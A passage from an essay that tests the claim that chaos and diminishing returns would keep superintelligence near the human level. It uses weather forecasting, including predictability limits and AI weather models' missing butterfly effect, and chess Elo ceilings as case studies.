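He admits that returns to intelligence may have been diminishing all along, with evolution still selecting for more of it because even a small gain was worthwhile, which would be compatible with Guinn's formula. As evidence that the returns have not run out within the human range, he cites a long-term American study of exceptionally talented young people. Researchers compared the top and bottom quarters of participants, all in roughly the top 1% for ability. In the top quarter, 32% earned doctorates, compared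 with 20% in the bottom quarter; 3% won tenure at one of the 50 leading American universities, compared with 0.4%; and 7.5% had patents, compared with 3.8%. In a separate group, selected for ability found in one person in 10,000, 19% had patents.

These figures are fairly weak evidence against Guinn. They show that greater ability continues to bring more success in science and in competition for academic jobs, but they don't measure how far ahead people can predict a chaotic system. Also, a slight advantage can be enough to win a job that only one candidate can have.

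Sotala's point about what makes a subject predictable bears more directly on the formula. Weather forecasters once relied mostly on guesswork because they had few reliable signs to go by. The atmosphere is still just as chaotic, but meteorological theory helped forecasters make better use of what they could observe, which reduced the part of d that comes from a bad model. A more intelligent forecaster might similarly find reliable signs in subjects that now look unpredictable.

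People's unaided models of the world leave plenty of room for improvement. Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that human mental simulations usually involve about three causal factors and six changes of state. Computer models can have tens of thousands of variables. More variables do not guarantee a better forecast, since each one needs data and adds its own errors, but the limit of three causes seems to reflect human working memory more than how the world works.

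Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *From AGI to ASI*. They write that superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", but they think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together. Most of their reasons concern the speed, memory and copying of digital minds, so they do not answer Guinn directly. A reader's comment on Heninger and Johnson illustrates the same distinction with an imagined AI that does the work of ten trillion unusually smart people, each thinking at a hundred times normal speed. It still could not predict everything, but it would clearly be far more capable than humanity.

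### Whether the argument proves too much

Unlike chimpanzees, people plan harvests, build dams and send spacecraft to other planets. Yet Guinn's reasoning would seem to show that humans cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also use cognition to predict and plan, they live in the same chaotic world, and the same logarithm applies to their forecasts, so a human should see only slightly further ahead and have only slightly more control over the future.

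The comparison also fits poorly with the difference between human and chimpanzee brains. Sotala cites the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Those two doublings in size went with an enormous change in ability. The brain's wiring must have changed too, but a modest gain in ability clearly doesn't always require exponentially more hardware.

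Guinn has a reasonable answer. His formula allows a large proportional gain for anyone who starts far from the limit, as the centimetre example shows. Chimpanzees measure almost nothing and have no written theories, so humans had a lot of predictable structure left to find. Perhaps humans have now found most of it, and what remains is mostly chaos.

The position is coherent, but it needs evidence that people have already discovered most of that structure. That would be hard to reconcile with the expectation that science will keep making progress for long. If people will learn to predict many more things over the next century, a more intelligent machine could learn to predict them too, and probably sooner.

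Guinn's discussion of neural networks is the closest he comes to such evidence. He points out that a network's performance typically rises quickly during training and then flattens, until more training or data brings no improvement. He also cites an image-recognition experiment in which adding layers to a network gave smaller and smaller gains. But a flat curve for one network does not show that nothing remains to be learned from the world, because a larger or better-designed network may continue to improve. Genewein and colleagues report that "scaling laws", which relate performance to the amount of computation, have predicted such improvements well over a limited range. They also note cases in which simple scaling laws fail, and the curves eventually flatten too. We cannot tell how much structure is left to learn from either the flattening of a single network or the success of larger ones.

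Guinn's answer would be most persuasive if it compared machines with humans who have tools. People now have satellites, particle detectors and supercomputers, and a superintelligence would need the same kinds of instruments to observe more than people can. Benthall's argument that thinking cannot replace new data supports this. Where missing measurements are the main problem, extra intelligence would help mostly by designing and building better instruments, which takes time and money. That would slow a machine's progress but would not keep it close to the human level.

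### Averages and probabilities

Chaos prevents exact long-term forecasts, but often leaves averages predictable. In Guinn's equation, no realistic measurement of the starting point is precise enough to predict x after a thousand steps. But from almost any starting point, the share of steps on which x is positive approaches the same value. A forecaster can learn that share by running the equation for long enough, and can then give the right odds that x will be positive at a step far in the future.

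*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) argues that apparent unpredictability often reflects a failure to find the right level of description. Its example is the air in a room, where individual molecules move chaotically but pressure, volume and temperature obey the simple ideal gas law. The argument is too optimistic as a general rule. Averaging works well for a gas because no single molecule has much influence on the pressure, but a single person can sometimes greatly influence a country.

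Guinn anticipates part of this reply. He notes that x in his equation always stays between −2 and 2, and that even a very crude measurement is enough to predict this, so a superintelligence could forecast the range almost no better than a human. The same can be true of averages. Once people know the gas law, a smarter mind cannot use it to predict the pressure much better than they can. So although predictable averages show that useful prediction is possible despite chaos, they don't show that a machine could be much better at it than people.

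An intelligence above the human level could still do better than people where a chaotic system has predictable averages that people have not found. Heninger and Johnson think that a superintelligence might discover such patterns, for example in how energy is spread across the swirls of a turbulent fluid. They also describe two kinds of chaos in which even averages can be unpredictable. In non-stationary chaos, the odds change unpredictably over time. In multistable chaos, a system can settle into any of several quite different patterns of behaviour, depending on how it starts. If economies and societies are like this, as seems plausible, long-run averages would be much less help in predicting them than in predicting a gas.

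### Whether intelligence is mostly prediction

Guinn's argument depends as much on the definition of intelligence as on the mathematics. The definition is easy to defend for animals, which benefit from thought only if it improves what they do. It also covers more than it seems to, because designing a bridge requires predicting how the bridge will behave, and prescribing a drug requires predicting how the patient will respond.

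But most such predictions don't involve following a chaotic system to its prediction horizon. The bridge has to stand in any likely wind, so the engineer doesn't need to know which gusts will come. Guinn's model fits mathematics even less well, because a proof starts from exact assumptions, so there is no measurement error to grow.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) restates the argument with this exception. It accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as proving theorems, writing code and playing chess, but argues that most real decisions concern societies, people, markets, ecosystems or the weather, where extra reasoning brings diminishing returns. This narrower claim is more defensible than Guinn's claim about intelligence as a whole. It still allows for a very large machine advantage in science and engineering, which have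 changed the world a great deal without anyone having to predict it far in advance.

Even where returns diminish, a small advantage may be worth a lot, as Guinn acknowledges. In his examples, a machine that could predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading, and clients would prefer an accountant who finds 3% more in tax savings. He therefore expects machines to replace many workers. He is less worried that they would outwit humanity, because their advantage in planning would be modest and people could use other machines as tools against them. But his trading example shows that a modest advantage in foresight can bring a large reward, since the trader who is five seconds ahead can take most of the profit.

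## Weather forecasting: machines ahead of humans under a known limit

Weather is a chaotic system whose predictability is unusually well documented. Meteorologists have been estimating how far ahead anyone could forecast it since the 1960s, and forecasting centres have scored their forecasts for decades. Guinn's *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research that limits local forecasts to 15 to 16 days, however much data or precision anyone adds, and concludes that this limit applies to every intelligent being. That is probably about right for day-to-day weather. But machines forecast far better than unaided people within that limit, so a hard limit on prediction does not by itself keep machines close to the human level.

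### Who is ahead of whom

Before computers, forecasters plotted telegraphed observations on charts and judged from experience how the patterns would move. Their forecasts were usually useful for the next day and sometimes for the day after. The first routine computer forecasts in the United States, in 1955, were no better than hand-drawn charts. The models then improved until their forecasts were useful about ten days ahead, while unaided forecasters did not improve on their range of a day or two. The machines' lead is clearly large, but its size is a historical estimate because no forecasting service now works without computers.

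Forecasters compete much better with weather models when they start from a model's output and correct it. David Novak and colleagues measured this in 2014 at the US Weather Prediction Center, using about two decades of its forecasts. For an inch or more of rain on the following day, the centre's staff scored 20 to 40% better than two American models and 5 to 15% better than the leading European one. But they did not beat the best automatic product, which improved on single models by combining many runs and correcting their known biases. These scores predate AI weather models, so they don't show how much a person can add to today's best systems.

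### How numerical forecasting works

A physics-based model stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity at each point of a three-dimensional grid covering the atmosphere. It uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how these values change over a few minutes, then repeats the calculation from the result. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, describe the model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was running at the time. It had over 900 million grid points, spaced about 9 kilometres apart on each of 137 levels. Each step covered 450 seconds, so a ten-day forecast took 1,920 steps. Individual clouds are too small for the grid to represent, so the model estimates their combined effect with simplified formulas.

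The calculation also needs a starting state, but there aren't instruments at all 900 million points. The centre therefore takes a forecast it made a few hours earlier and adjusts it to fit the newest readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. The errors that remain are the *d* in the horizon formula. To find out how much these errors affect the forecast, forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting states. This set of runs is called an *ensemble*, and the forecast is reliable for as long as the runs stay close together.

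The standard score measures the large-scale pattern about 5.5 kilometres up, where half the atmosphere's mass lies below. Forecasters subtract the seasonal average from both the forecast and the real pattern, then calculate the correlation between what is left:

anomaly correlation = average(f × a) / (spread of f × spread of a)

Here f is the forecast's departure from normal at each place and a is the actual departure. A perfect forecast scores 1 and a random one about 0. By convention, a forecast is useful while the score stays above 0.6.

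Zhang and colleagues report that, by that measure, ECMWF's forecasts were useful for about 7 days in the late 1980s and about 10 days thirty years later, a gain of one day per decade. Forecasts of hurricane tracks improved at nearly the same rate. The US National Hurricane Center's five-day forecasts had a smaller average error in 2016 than its two-day forecasts had in 1990.

Over the same thirty years, the computing power of the big forecasting centres grew more than a millionfold, and satellites began observing oceans that had hardly any instruments. These inputs grew exponentially, while the number of days ahead that forecasters could predict grew at a roughly steady rate, as we would expect from Guinn's argument. The extra days were still very valuable to people in the path of a hurricane.

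### Models that learn from past weather

AI weather models are neural networks that take the state of the atmosphere as input and predict its state 6 to 24 hours later. Apart from a few hybrids, they contain no equations of motion. Their developers train them on a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. The usual one, ERA5, supplies about 40 years of training data. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error in its predictions. To make a ten-day forecast, the trained network repeatedly takes its own output as the next input.

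Google DeepMind's GraphCast made the approach famous in 2023. It has about 37 million parameters and forecasts in six-hour steps. According to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026), GraphCast beat the best operational system on 90% of 1,380 targets and produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute.

GraphCast produces a single forecast and is trained to minimize average error. If a storm may go either north or south, the forecast with the lowest expected error is a weak, blurred storm in between. DeepMind's next system, GenCast, avoids much of this blurring. It starts from random noise and refines it into one possible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead. Different samples of noise give different possibilities, which together form an ensemble. DeepMind reported that GenCast's ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based ones on 97% of 1,320 targets.

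Weather services have since adopted learned models. ECMWF put its own, the AIFS, into operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. It reported improvements of up to 20% over its physics-based forecasts on some measures. In December 2025, the American agency NOAA introduced learned models and said that its ensemble's forecasts stayed useful for 18 to 24 hours longer. That is about a decade's progress at the old rate, though NOAA was improving on a physics-based ensemble that had trailed ECMWF's.

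Learned models forecast slightly better than physics-based ones, and forecast skill is near its ceiling. Their advantage in speed is far larger, with no ceiling nearby. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, put it at 10,000 to 100,000 times.

Learned forecasting systems still depend on their physics-based predecessors, which helped produce their training data and usually supply their starting states. They also do worse on weather unlike anything in their training. Live in the Future describes an April 2026 test in which Zhongwei Zhang, Sebastian Engelke and colleagues compared five learned systems with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. The physics-based model was better at forecasting record-breaking extremes.

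### Why finer measurement buys less and less time

The simple horizon formula sets no finite limit, but the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found a reason to expect one. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he proposed that some fluids that follow fixed laws are, to any observer, indistinguishable from systems that behave partly at random.

His argument depends on the air moving at many scales at once. A small cloud changes completely within an hour, while a low-pressure system lasts for days, so errors in small features grow fastest. Soon the forecast puts the clouds in entirely the wrong places and those errors can grow no further, but by then they have disturbed the slightly larger features around them. The errors then spread more slowly to still larger features, until they reach whole weather systems.

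Better measurement delays this process by starting it at a smaller scale, where each step is quicker. In a common type of turbulence, the time an error takes to spread to features twice as large is proportional to the two-thirds power of their size. Halving the size cuts the time to 63% of what it was. Suppose errors in features 1,000 kilometres across take four days to ruin the forecast for features twice as wide. If errors start at 500 kilometres, they need another 2.5 days first; if they start at 250 kilometres, 1.6 days more. However small the first error, the total cannot exceed

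4 + 2.5 + 1.6 + 1.0 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.63) = 10.8 days

The table compares this with a fluid in which every doubling in size takes four days, which gives the simple logarithmic law.

| Size of the features where errors start | Horizon if every doubling takes four days | Horizon if smaller doublings are quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 4 days | 4.0 days |
| 500 km | 8 days | 6.5 days |
| 250 km | 12 days | 8.1 days |
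| 125 km | 16 days | 9.1 days |
| about 1 km | 44 days | 10.7 days |
| about 1 m | 84 days | 10.8 days |
| no errors at any size | no limit | 10.8 days |

Observing the atmosphere at every metre instead of every kilometre would add 40 days in the middle column and about an hour and a half in the last column.

Whether there is a limit to how far ahead a fluid's motion can be predicted depends on how its energy is shared among large and small motions. If energy falls off with the third power of the wavenumber (the number of waves that fit around the globe) or more steeply, there need not be a limit, but if it falls off more gently, there is one. Observations of the atmosphere show both patterns. Energy falls off steeply for large weather systems and more gently, with an exponent of 5/3, for motions smaller than about 400 kilometres.

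Lorenz's calculation was flawed because he emphasised the results for the gentle pattern but used equations for a two-dimensional fluid, which produce the steep one. Rotunno and Snyder (2008), in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, repeated the calculation with equations suited to each pattern. They found unlimited predictability for the steep pattern and a finite range for the gentle one, so Lorenz's conclusion held. A dissenting paper, *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001), finds that many interacting motions can make the large scales more predictable. But it relies on two-dimensional equations, so it may apply more to the steep pattern than to real storms.

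Lorenz (1975) himself wrote that the theory doesn't establish how quickly predictability decays, so it doesn't give the limit in days. He added that the first estimates of the rate came from very simple models. The familiar two-week limit comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days.

### Measuring the ceiling

Zhang and colleagues made a more careful estimate with ECMWF's 9-kilometre model. They ran ten 20-day forecasts from each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. The starting states in each set of ten differed by about as much as ECMWF's real uncertainty about the starting state. The team then repeated the forecasts with differences a tenth as large. Every run used the same model, so forecasts from the same date disagreed only because their starting states differed.

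With realistic errors, the forecasts took 10 to 12 days to become as different from each other as random weather for the season. With errors a tenth as large, they took 14 to 15 days. Two 15-day forecasts for January 2016 began from almost identical states, but only one predicted extreme cold over most of the United States. Neither predicted the cold that actually arrived in northern Europe.

An equation fits the growth of the errors well:

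dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the energy of the error as a share of its maximum. Without β this is the logistic equation again, with error in the place of capability. The β term represents the new errors that the smallest motions keep adding. Because of these errors, the forecast range has a ceiling instead of growing with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. With illustrative values of 0.5 per day for α and 0.001 per day for β, which give delays much like the ones in the experiment, an error that starts at 1% of the maximum reaches half the maximum after 8.8 days. An error that starts at 0.01%, which corresponds to measurements ten times as accurate, takes 12.3 days, and one that starts at exactly zero takes 12.4. If β were zero, the first two cases would take 9.2 and 18.4 days, and an error that started at zero would stay there.

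The team's estimates also show progress getting harder. Forecasts would extend a day further if today's starting errors were cut by about 20%, and two days further if they were halved. If the logarithmic law held, with each halving adding two more days, a tenfold cut would add 6.6 days, but in the experiments it added between three and five. Beyond a tenfold cut, the equation implies that improvements would add only hours or minutes.

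The limit is much shorter for small features. Even with nearly perfect starting data, forecasts of wind patterns less than 200 kilometres across fail within three days, and forecasts of patterns under 1,000 kilometres fail within ten. The limit is longer for some averages. Ensemble forecasts can beat the long-run averages for about 23 days because they give odds instead of a single prediction.

Because the atmosphere runs only once, these estimates have to measure how models diverge, which is an unavoidable weakness. Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh objected to the method partly because real models have errors. Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”*, answered that model error doesn't affect the intrinsic limit, which assumes a nearly perfect model. That is true by definition, but the estimate is still only as good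 as the model's simulation of small-scale turbulence. A shorter test with an American model on a 3-kilometre grid gave similar error growth, though the team could do only one pair of runs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that better models would contain more small-scale instability, and that the true limit is therefore shorter than they estimated.

This limit does not yet constrain today's forecasts. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined ensemble forecasts of two winter storms and found that most of the initial error was in the largest patterns. They suggested that such errors may often be what limits a forecast. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, estimated that the limit would begin to constrain forecasts once the starting error fell to 10 to 20% of its present size. Until then, better observations should extend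 forecasts roughly as the logarithmic law predicts. This may be why the gain of a day per decade has continued for so long.

### The missing butterfly effect

Many meteorologists use the term *butterfly effect* to mean the rapid growth of tiny errors. Selz and Craig tested whether a learned model that forecasts well, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, could also be used to measure the limit this growth puts on forecasting. They made five forecasts that differed at the start by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty, and did the same with a physics-based model called ICON. After three days, the differences in wind energy among Pangu-Weather's forecasts were about 100,000 times smaller than among ICON's. Errors in Pangu-Weather grew at the same modest rate however small they were. If the real atmosphere behaved this way, there would be no limit to how far ahead weather could be predicted.

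The two meteorologists extended the test to six learned models in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). As they shrank the starting errors, ICON's forecast horizon grew steadily at first, then levelled off at 12 to 13 days. They counted a forecast as lost at an earlier point than Zhang's team did, so the two figures are closer than they look. The horizons of Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger model, showed no sign of levelling off. GraphCast's levelled off at about 15 days, but because of rounding errors. The graphics chips that run such models round numbers coarsely, and the resulting errors were larger than the tiny changes being studied. On an ordinary processor, the noise in GraphCast fell, and in two other models both the noise and the apparent limit disappeared.

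Chen and colleagues examined newer models designed to produce ensembles, including GenCast and the AIFS. They report that errors spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but that the models poorly reproduce the fast early growth at small scales. At about 400 kilometres, three of the four models started with errors already near their maximum, so little growth was possible. Only NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and learning, started with errors small enough to grow much at that scale, and it did not show the fast early growth. All the tests also start from the same day in June 2021.

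*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces both the missing butterfly effect and the models' accuracy to their training data, ERA5, which leaves out small, fast motions. A network trained on ERA5 can learn how those motions affect the large patterns on average without simulating them, and so avoid the errors that simulating them would introduce.

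The team tested this on a simplified atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables about seven times as accurately as networks given the full data. But only the networks given the full data showed something like the butterfly effect.

Pangu-Weather, which has versions that move forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time, gave a similar result. The 24-hour version had no butterfly effect and made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version had something close to one and made useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop may be due to accumulated error, since the 1-hour version runs its network 24 times to cover a day and each run adds an error. The simplified atmosphere is better evidence because the team could also vary which variables a network received.

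If this explanation is right, learned models remove some of the error that forecasters had been adding themselves, without gaining any information about where the real small-scale motions are. A model in which tiny errors stay tiny can still make excellent forecasts from today's imperfect starting states, but it cannot show what would happen if those states were almost perfect.

### Skill beyond thirty days, with hindsight

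*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim looked for starting states from which GraphCast would make better forecasts. They ran a forecast from the ERA5 state, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error. Then they adjusted all the numbers slightly and repeated this hundreds of times, gradually including more days.

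Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% every time. In 61 cases tuned over 32 days, the forecasts stayed useful by the usual 0.6 standard for 27.5 days and kept some measurable skill for 33 days.

No forecaster could have issued these forecasts, because finding the starting state for a month-long forecast requires data from the month being forecast. Vonich and Hakim say they have no method for finding such states in real time. They claim that good starting states exist, which they think is easiest to explain if the atmosphere's large patterns are predictable for a month and small-scale errors affect them only weakly.

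A less exciting explanation is that the procedure put some information about the later weather into the starting state. In the version of GraphCast used, a starting state contains roughly ten million adjustable numbers. In a model without a butterfly effect, small changes to those numbers can steer the forecast for weeks. The adjustments might be correcting GraphCast's own faults as well as errors in the measurements.

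Vonich and Hakim tested whether the adjustments were specific to GraphCast by giving the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather. The adjustments reduced GraphCast's error four days ahead by 62%, but they reduced Pangu-Weather's by only 21% and made some of its forecasts worse. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, which accounts for some of the gap. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments mix real corrections with ones specific to GraphCast. The average adjustment looks physically sensible, since it strengthens a tropical circulation that other evidence suggests ERA5 makes too weak. However, adding that average to every starting state reduced errors by only 1 or 2%.

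The precision of the arithmetic also mattered. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the pair stopped tuning at 14 days because longer forecasts needed ever finer adjustments, and they had to use 64-bit numbers to reach a month. Even on the optimistic reading, a real forecaster would need far more accurate starting states to forecast that far ahead. A convincing test, which Vonich and Hakim suggest trying, would put the adjusted states into a physics-based model that has the butterfly effect. Until someone does this, two weeks remains the better estimate for day-to-day weather, though it is less secure than it looked in 2019.

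### How far the case generalises

A ceiling of 14 or 15 days is at least seven times the range of a forecaster without computers, but only about one and a half times that of the best systems. Guinn's claim that a superintelligence would forecast little further ahead than people do is therefore close to the truth for a civilisation with satellites and supercomputers, but badly wrong for a person working by hand from a chart.

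Most of the machines' lead came from instruments, a century of physics and a vast amount of arithmetic, rather than from superior intelligence in any ordinary sense. The learned models better show what cleverer inference can add, because they work from much the same observations as the physics-based ones. Better inference gained them perhaps a day, whereas it could gain nothing in the case of Benthall's coin. That day is a respectable improvement but a small fraction of the whole lead. Near this limit, a more intelligent forecaster would need better measurements more than better reasoning.

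Weather is also unusually well suited to machine prediction. Its physical laws are known, instruments measure it across the planet, every forecast is scored within days, and forecasts don't affect the weather. Each of these advantages helped machines get close to the limit of predictability, and a machine predicting an election or a war would lack most of them.

The human side of the comparison may also be unusual, because evolution gave people almost no talent for tracking pressure systems across an ocean. Since people did evolve to predict one another, they could, without aids, be much closer to the limit in social matters than in weather forecasting, wherever that limit is.

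No one can yet measure the limit of prediction in economics or politics the way Zhang and colleagues estimated it for weather. Their simulation of the atmosphere was realistic enough that they could change its starting state by a known amount and count the days until the runs diverged. No simulation of a society is nearly as realistic, so an economic or political forecaster who stops improving may have reached the limit or may just lack a better method.

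## Chess: how far above humans a ceiling lies depends on the scale

Chess lacks most of the obstacles that make weather and societies hard to predict. Both players see the whole board, the rules are exact, and there is no measurement error to grow. Every position has at least one best move, and a large enough search would find it. Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. So chess skill has a ceiling, though nobody can compute it. Machines have been ahead of the best humans for almost thirty years, but how far ahead they are, and how much room is left above them, depends on the scale used to measure skill. The same problem applies to any claim that intelligence could rise "far above" the human level.

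### What a chess rating measures

Chess players use a scale devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. It predicts the score of player A against player B from the difference between their ratings, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

The ratio of A's expected score to B's is 10^(lead/400) to 1, where the lead is A's rating minus B's. A 100-point lead gives A an expected score of 64%. A 400-point lead gives 91%, a ratio of 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead gives 99%, a ratio of 100 to 1.

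According to Report's *FIDE reytinqi* (2026), Magnus Carlsen led the international chess federation's December 2026 list with a rating of 2804. He should score about 64% against the player in 29th place, who had 2707. The usual reference for chess programs is CCRL (2026), a set of rating lists that testers compile by playing engines against each other. The engine Stockfish 17.1 tops its May 2026 list for fast games with 3792. The table compares these ratings with those of an older engine, Carlsen at his peak and a 2018 estimate for perfect play.

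| | Rating | Odds against Carlsen at 2804, taking the ratings at face value |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsen at his peak | 2882 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Komodo, a leading engine of 2016 | 3358 | 24 to 1 |
| Perfect play, on one estimate | about 3600 | 98 to 1 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 | 295 to 1 |

The table contains an impossible result, since no engine can be better than perfect. The ratings come from separate groups of players, and the formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every engine on a list would not change any prediction. People and engines very rarely play each other in serious games, so there are few results with which to compare their lists. Ratings also depend on the conditions of play. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) puts Stockfish 18 at 4103 for Fischer Random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. That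 engine is newer, but the difference of over 300 points doesn't necessarily mean it is much stronger.

Even with a fixed pair of ratings, the size of the lead depends on whether it is measured by average score per game or by matches won. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern calculates that Komodo would have scored 94% against Carlsen at his peak, but would have won about 99.8% of five-game matches. The match figure ignores draws because it treats the expected score as a chance of winning, but Carlsen would still have had almost no chance of winning a match.

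### Where perfect play lies

The computer scientist Ed Felten explained in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) why the Elo scale must have a top. A player who chooses a wrong move 1% of the time makes about one mistake every two games, if a game lasts fifty moves. Against an opponent who never makes mistakes, this player would score 50% in the games where it made none and at worst lose all the others, for an overall score of at least 25%. That score corresponds to a gap of 191 Elo points, so perfect play can be no more than about 200 points above this player.

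The same calculation works for weaker players. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly, though nobody has proved it. If so, anyone who plays a perfect opponent can only draw or lose.

| Share of games drawn with a perfect opponent | Score | Points below perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 1,320 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 920 |
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 512 |
| 1 in 2 | 25% | 191 |
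| 9 in 10 | 45% | 35 |

So the rating gap between the best human and the ceiling depends on how often the human could draw against a perfect player, which nobody can test without one. Felten cites research by Ken Regan for the estimate of 3600. If that estimate is right, Carlsen at his present rating would draw about one game in fifty against a perfect player. This method would place anyone who never managed a draw infinitely far below perfect play, even a strong amateur who could beat most people at a local club.

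Felten estimated Stockfish's rating at around 3400 and that of DeepMind's AlphaZero at perhaps 3500. He expected AlphaZero to score about 36% against perfect play. Engine ratings had been rising by about 50 points a year, so he predicted that progress would flatten within a few years.

Today's ratings above 3600 don't refute Felten's forecast, because the rating lists have no common zero. Results between strong engines are better evidence. In *Diary STC rating list*, Schröder (2026) tested a new version of Stockfish in 27,000 games against other engines. It won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358, which puts it about 100 points above its average opponent. Perfect players would never lose from a balanced position, but these opponents lost about a third of their games. Testers sometimes choose openings that favour one side, so not every loss proves a mistake. Still, eight years after Felten's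 forecast, it was apparently possible to play better than many very strong engines.

Chess engines do seem to be getting closer to the ceiling. In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026), the engines ranked fifth to tenth drew between 61% and 67% of their games. If two engines draw two-thirds of their games against each other, the better one can score at most 67%, by winning all the rest, which corresponds to a lead of 120 rating points. As play improves and draws become more common, the largest possible lead shrinks, so a small rating gain near the top may represent a large reduction in errors.

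People can measure the ceiling directly in chess positions with seven or fewer pieces, because programs have worked out the perfect result of every one. A chess master who commented on Felten's post suggested making engines play such positions without access to the answers and counting how often they choose a worse move. This would give a real error rate, though only for endings, and engines might make mistakes more or less often with a full board.

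A perfect player would not necessarily have the highest rating. If it only avoided turning a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, it might treat every drawing move as equally good, including moves that let a weak opponent escape with a draw. An engine that sets difficult problems could win more games against fallible players, even if it sometimes made mistakes. The ceiling for beating opponents is therefore different from the ceiling for avoiding errors, and it depends on who the opponents are.

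### One record of progress, two curves

Felten's main argument came from an earlier post for Princeton CITP. He observed that chess programs' ratings had risen in almost a straight line for over thirty years, while computing power grew by about 60% a year and algorithms improved at a similar pace. Exponential growth in the inputs had produced only linear growth in ratings.

Ord points out that Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength. Statisticians define strength so that the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths. On that scale, the same chess progress is exponential. At 50 Elo points a year, a program's odds against a fixed opponent double every 2.4 years. Over thirty years, the rating rises by 1,500 points and the odds grow about 5,600-fold. Ord doubts that either the linear or the exponential description is right.

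Felten defends the Elo rating as the more natural scale because chess officials adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI, and because the US Chess Federation sorts human players into classes that are each 200 points wide. These are reasonable grounds for using Elo to compare people, but they don't show that 200 points always represents the same amount of intelligence. A reader objected that chess results only put players in order, and that any numbers attached to the order are arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess, but said that many other tasks have an obvious measure, such as the share of pictures that a program labels wrongly.

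Returns to computation diminished on both scales, though they look much worse in Elo. At Felten's rate of 60% a year, computing power would have grown more than a millionfold over the thirty years in which the odds grew 5,600-fold. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore went with only a fourfold increase in the odds, and part of that was due to better algorithms.

### Guinn's search experiment

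Guinn's chess experiment in *Limits of the Technological Singularity* does not use ratings. When one player always beats another, he sees no way to decide whether the winner is twice as good or a million times as good. He therefore measured how often a longer search finds a different move.

Chess is his example of exponential branching. Each move allows many replies, so the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. Looking a little further ahead takes many times more work, even though chess is not chaotic.

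Guinn had Stockfish play itself 100 times and stopped each game after 20 moves, which gave him 100 different positions. For each one, he limited how many positions the engine could search, recorded its preferred move, then doubled the limit and repeated the search. His standard was the three best moves from a search of 2^34 positions, about 17 billion, which ran for roughly four hours.

As the engine searched more positions, it chose the standard moves more often, but this improvement soon levelled off. It was as likely to choose one of them after 2^23 positions (about 8 million) as after 2^30 (about a billion). Beyond about 2^19 positions, each doubling changed the engine's preferred move only about 5% of the time. Guinn concludes that extra computation soon brings only modest gains.

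The share of moves that changed with each doubling of the search, 5%, did not fall as the searches grew, so there was no sign that the engine was running out of moves to change. In a fifty-move game, that is two or three different moves per doubling. A change can affect the result if it replaces a losing move with a drawing one, but not if the two moves are equally good.

Guinn found that each of the seven doublings from 2^23 to 2^30 changed about one in twenty of the engine's choices, yet the engine agreed with the standard no more often at the end. Both results can hold only if most of the changes made no difference to that agreement. The old and new moves may have been about equally good, or the standard may have been too coarse to show an improvement, because it accepted any of three moves. If the best move wins and the third best only draws, choosing either counts as a success.

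With a sample of only 100 positions, chance also matters a lot. If the true rate of change is 5%, the measured rate will often be 3% or 7%, so the experiment could easily miss an improvement of a few percentage points. Finally, the standard comes from Stockfish itself, so the experiment cannot reveal better moves that a different kind of player would find. Guinn reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish decisively in a 1,000-game match. At least some of the room for improvement over Stockfish was therefore in how a player judges positions, and a longer search by the same engine might never have found it.

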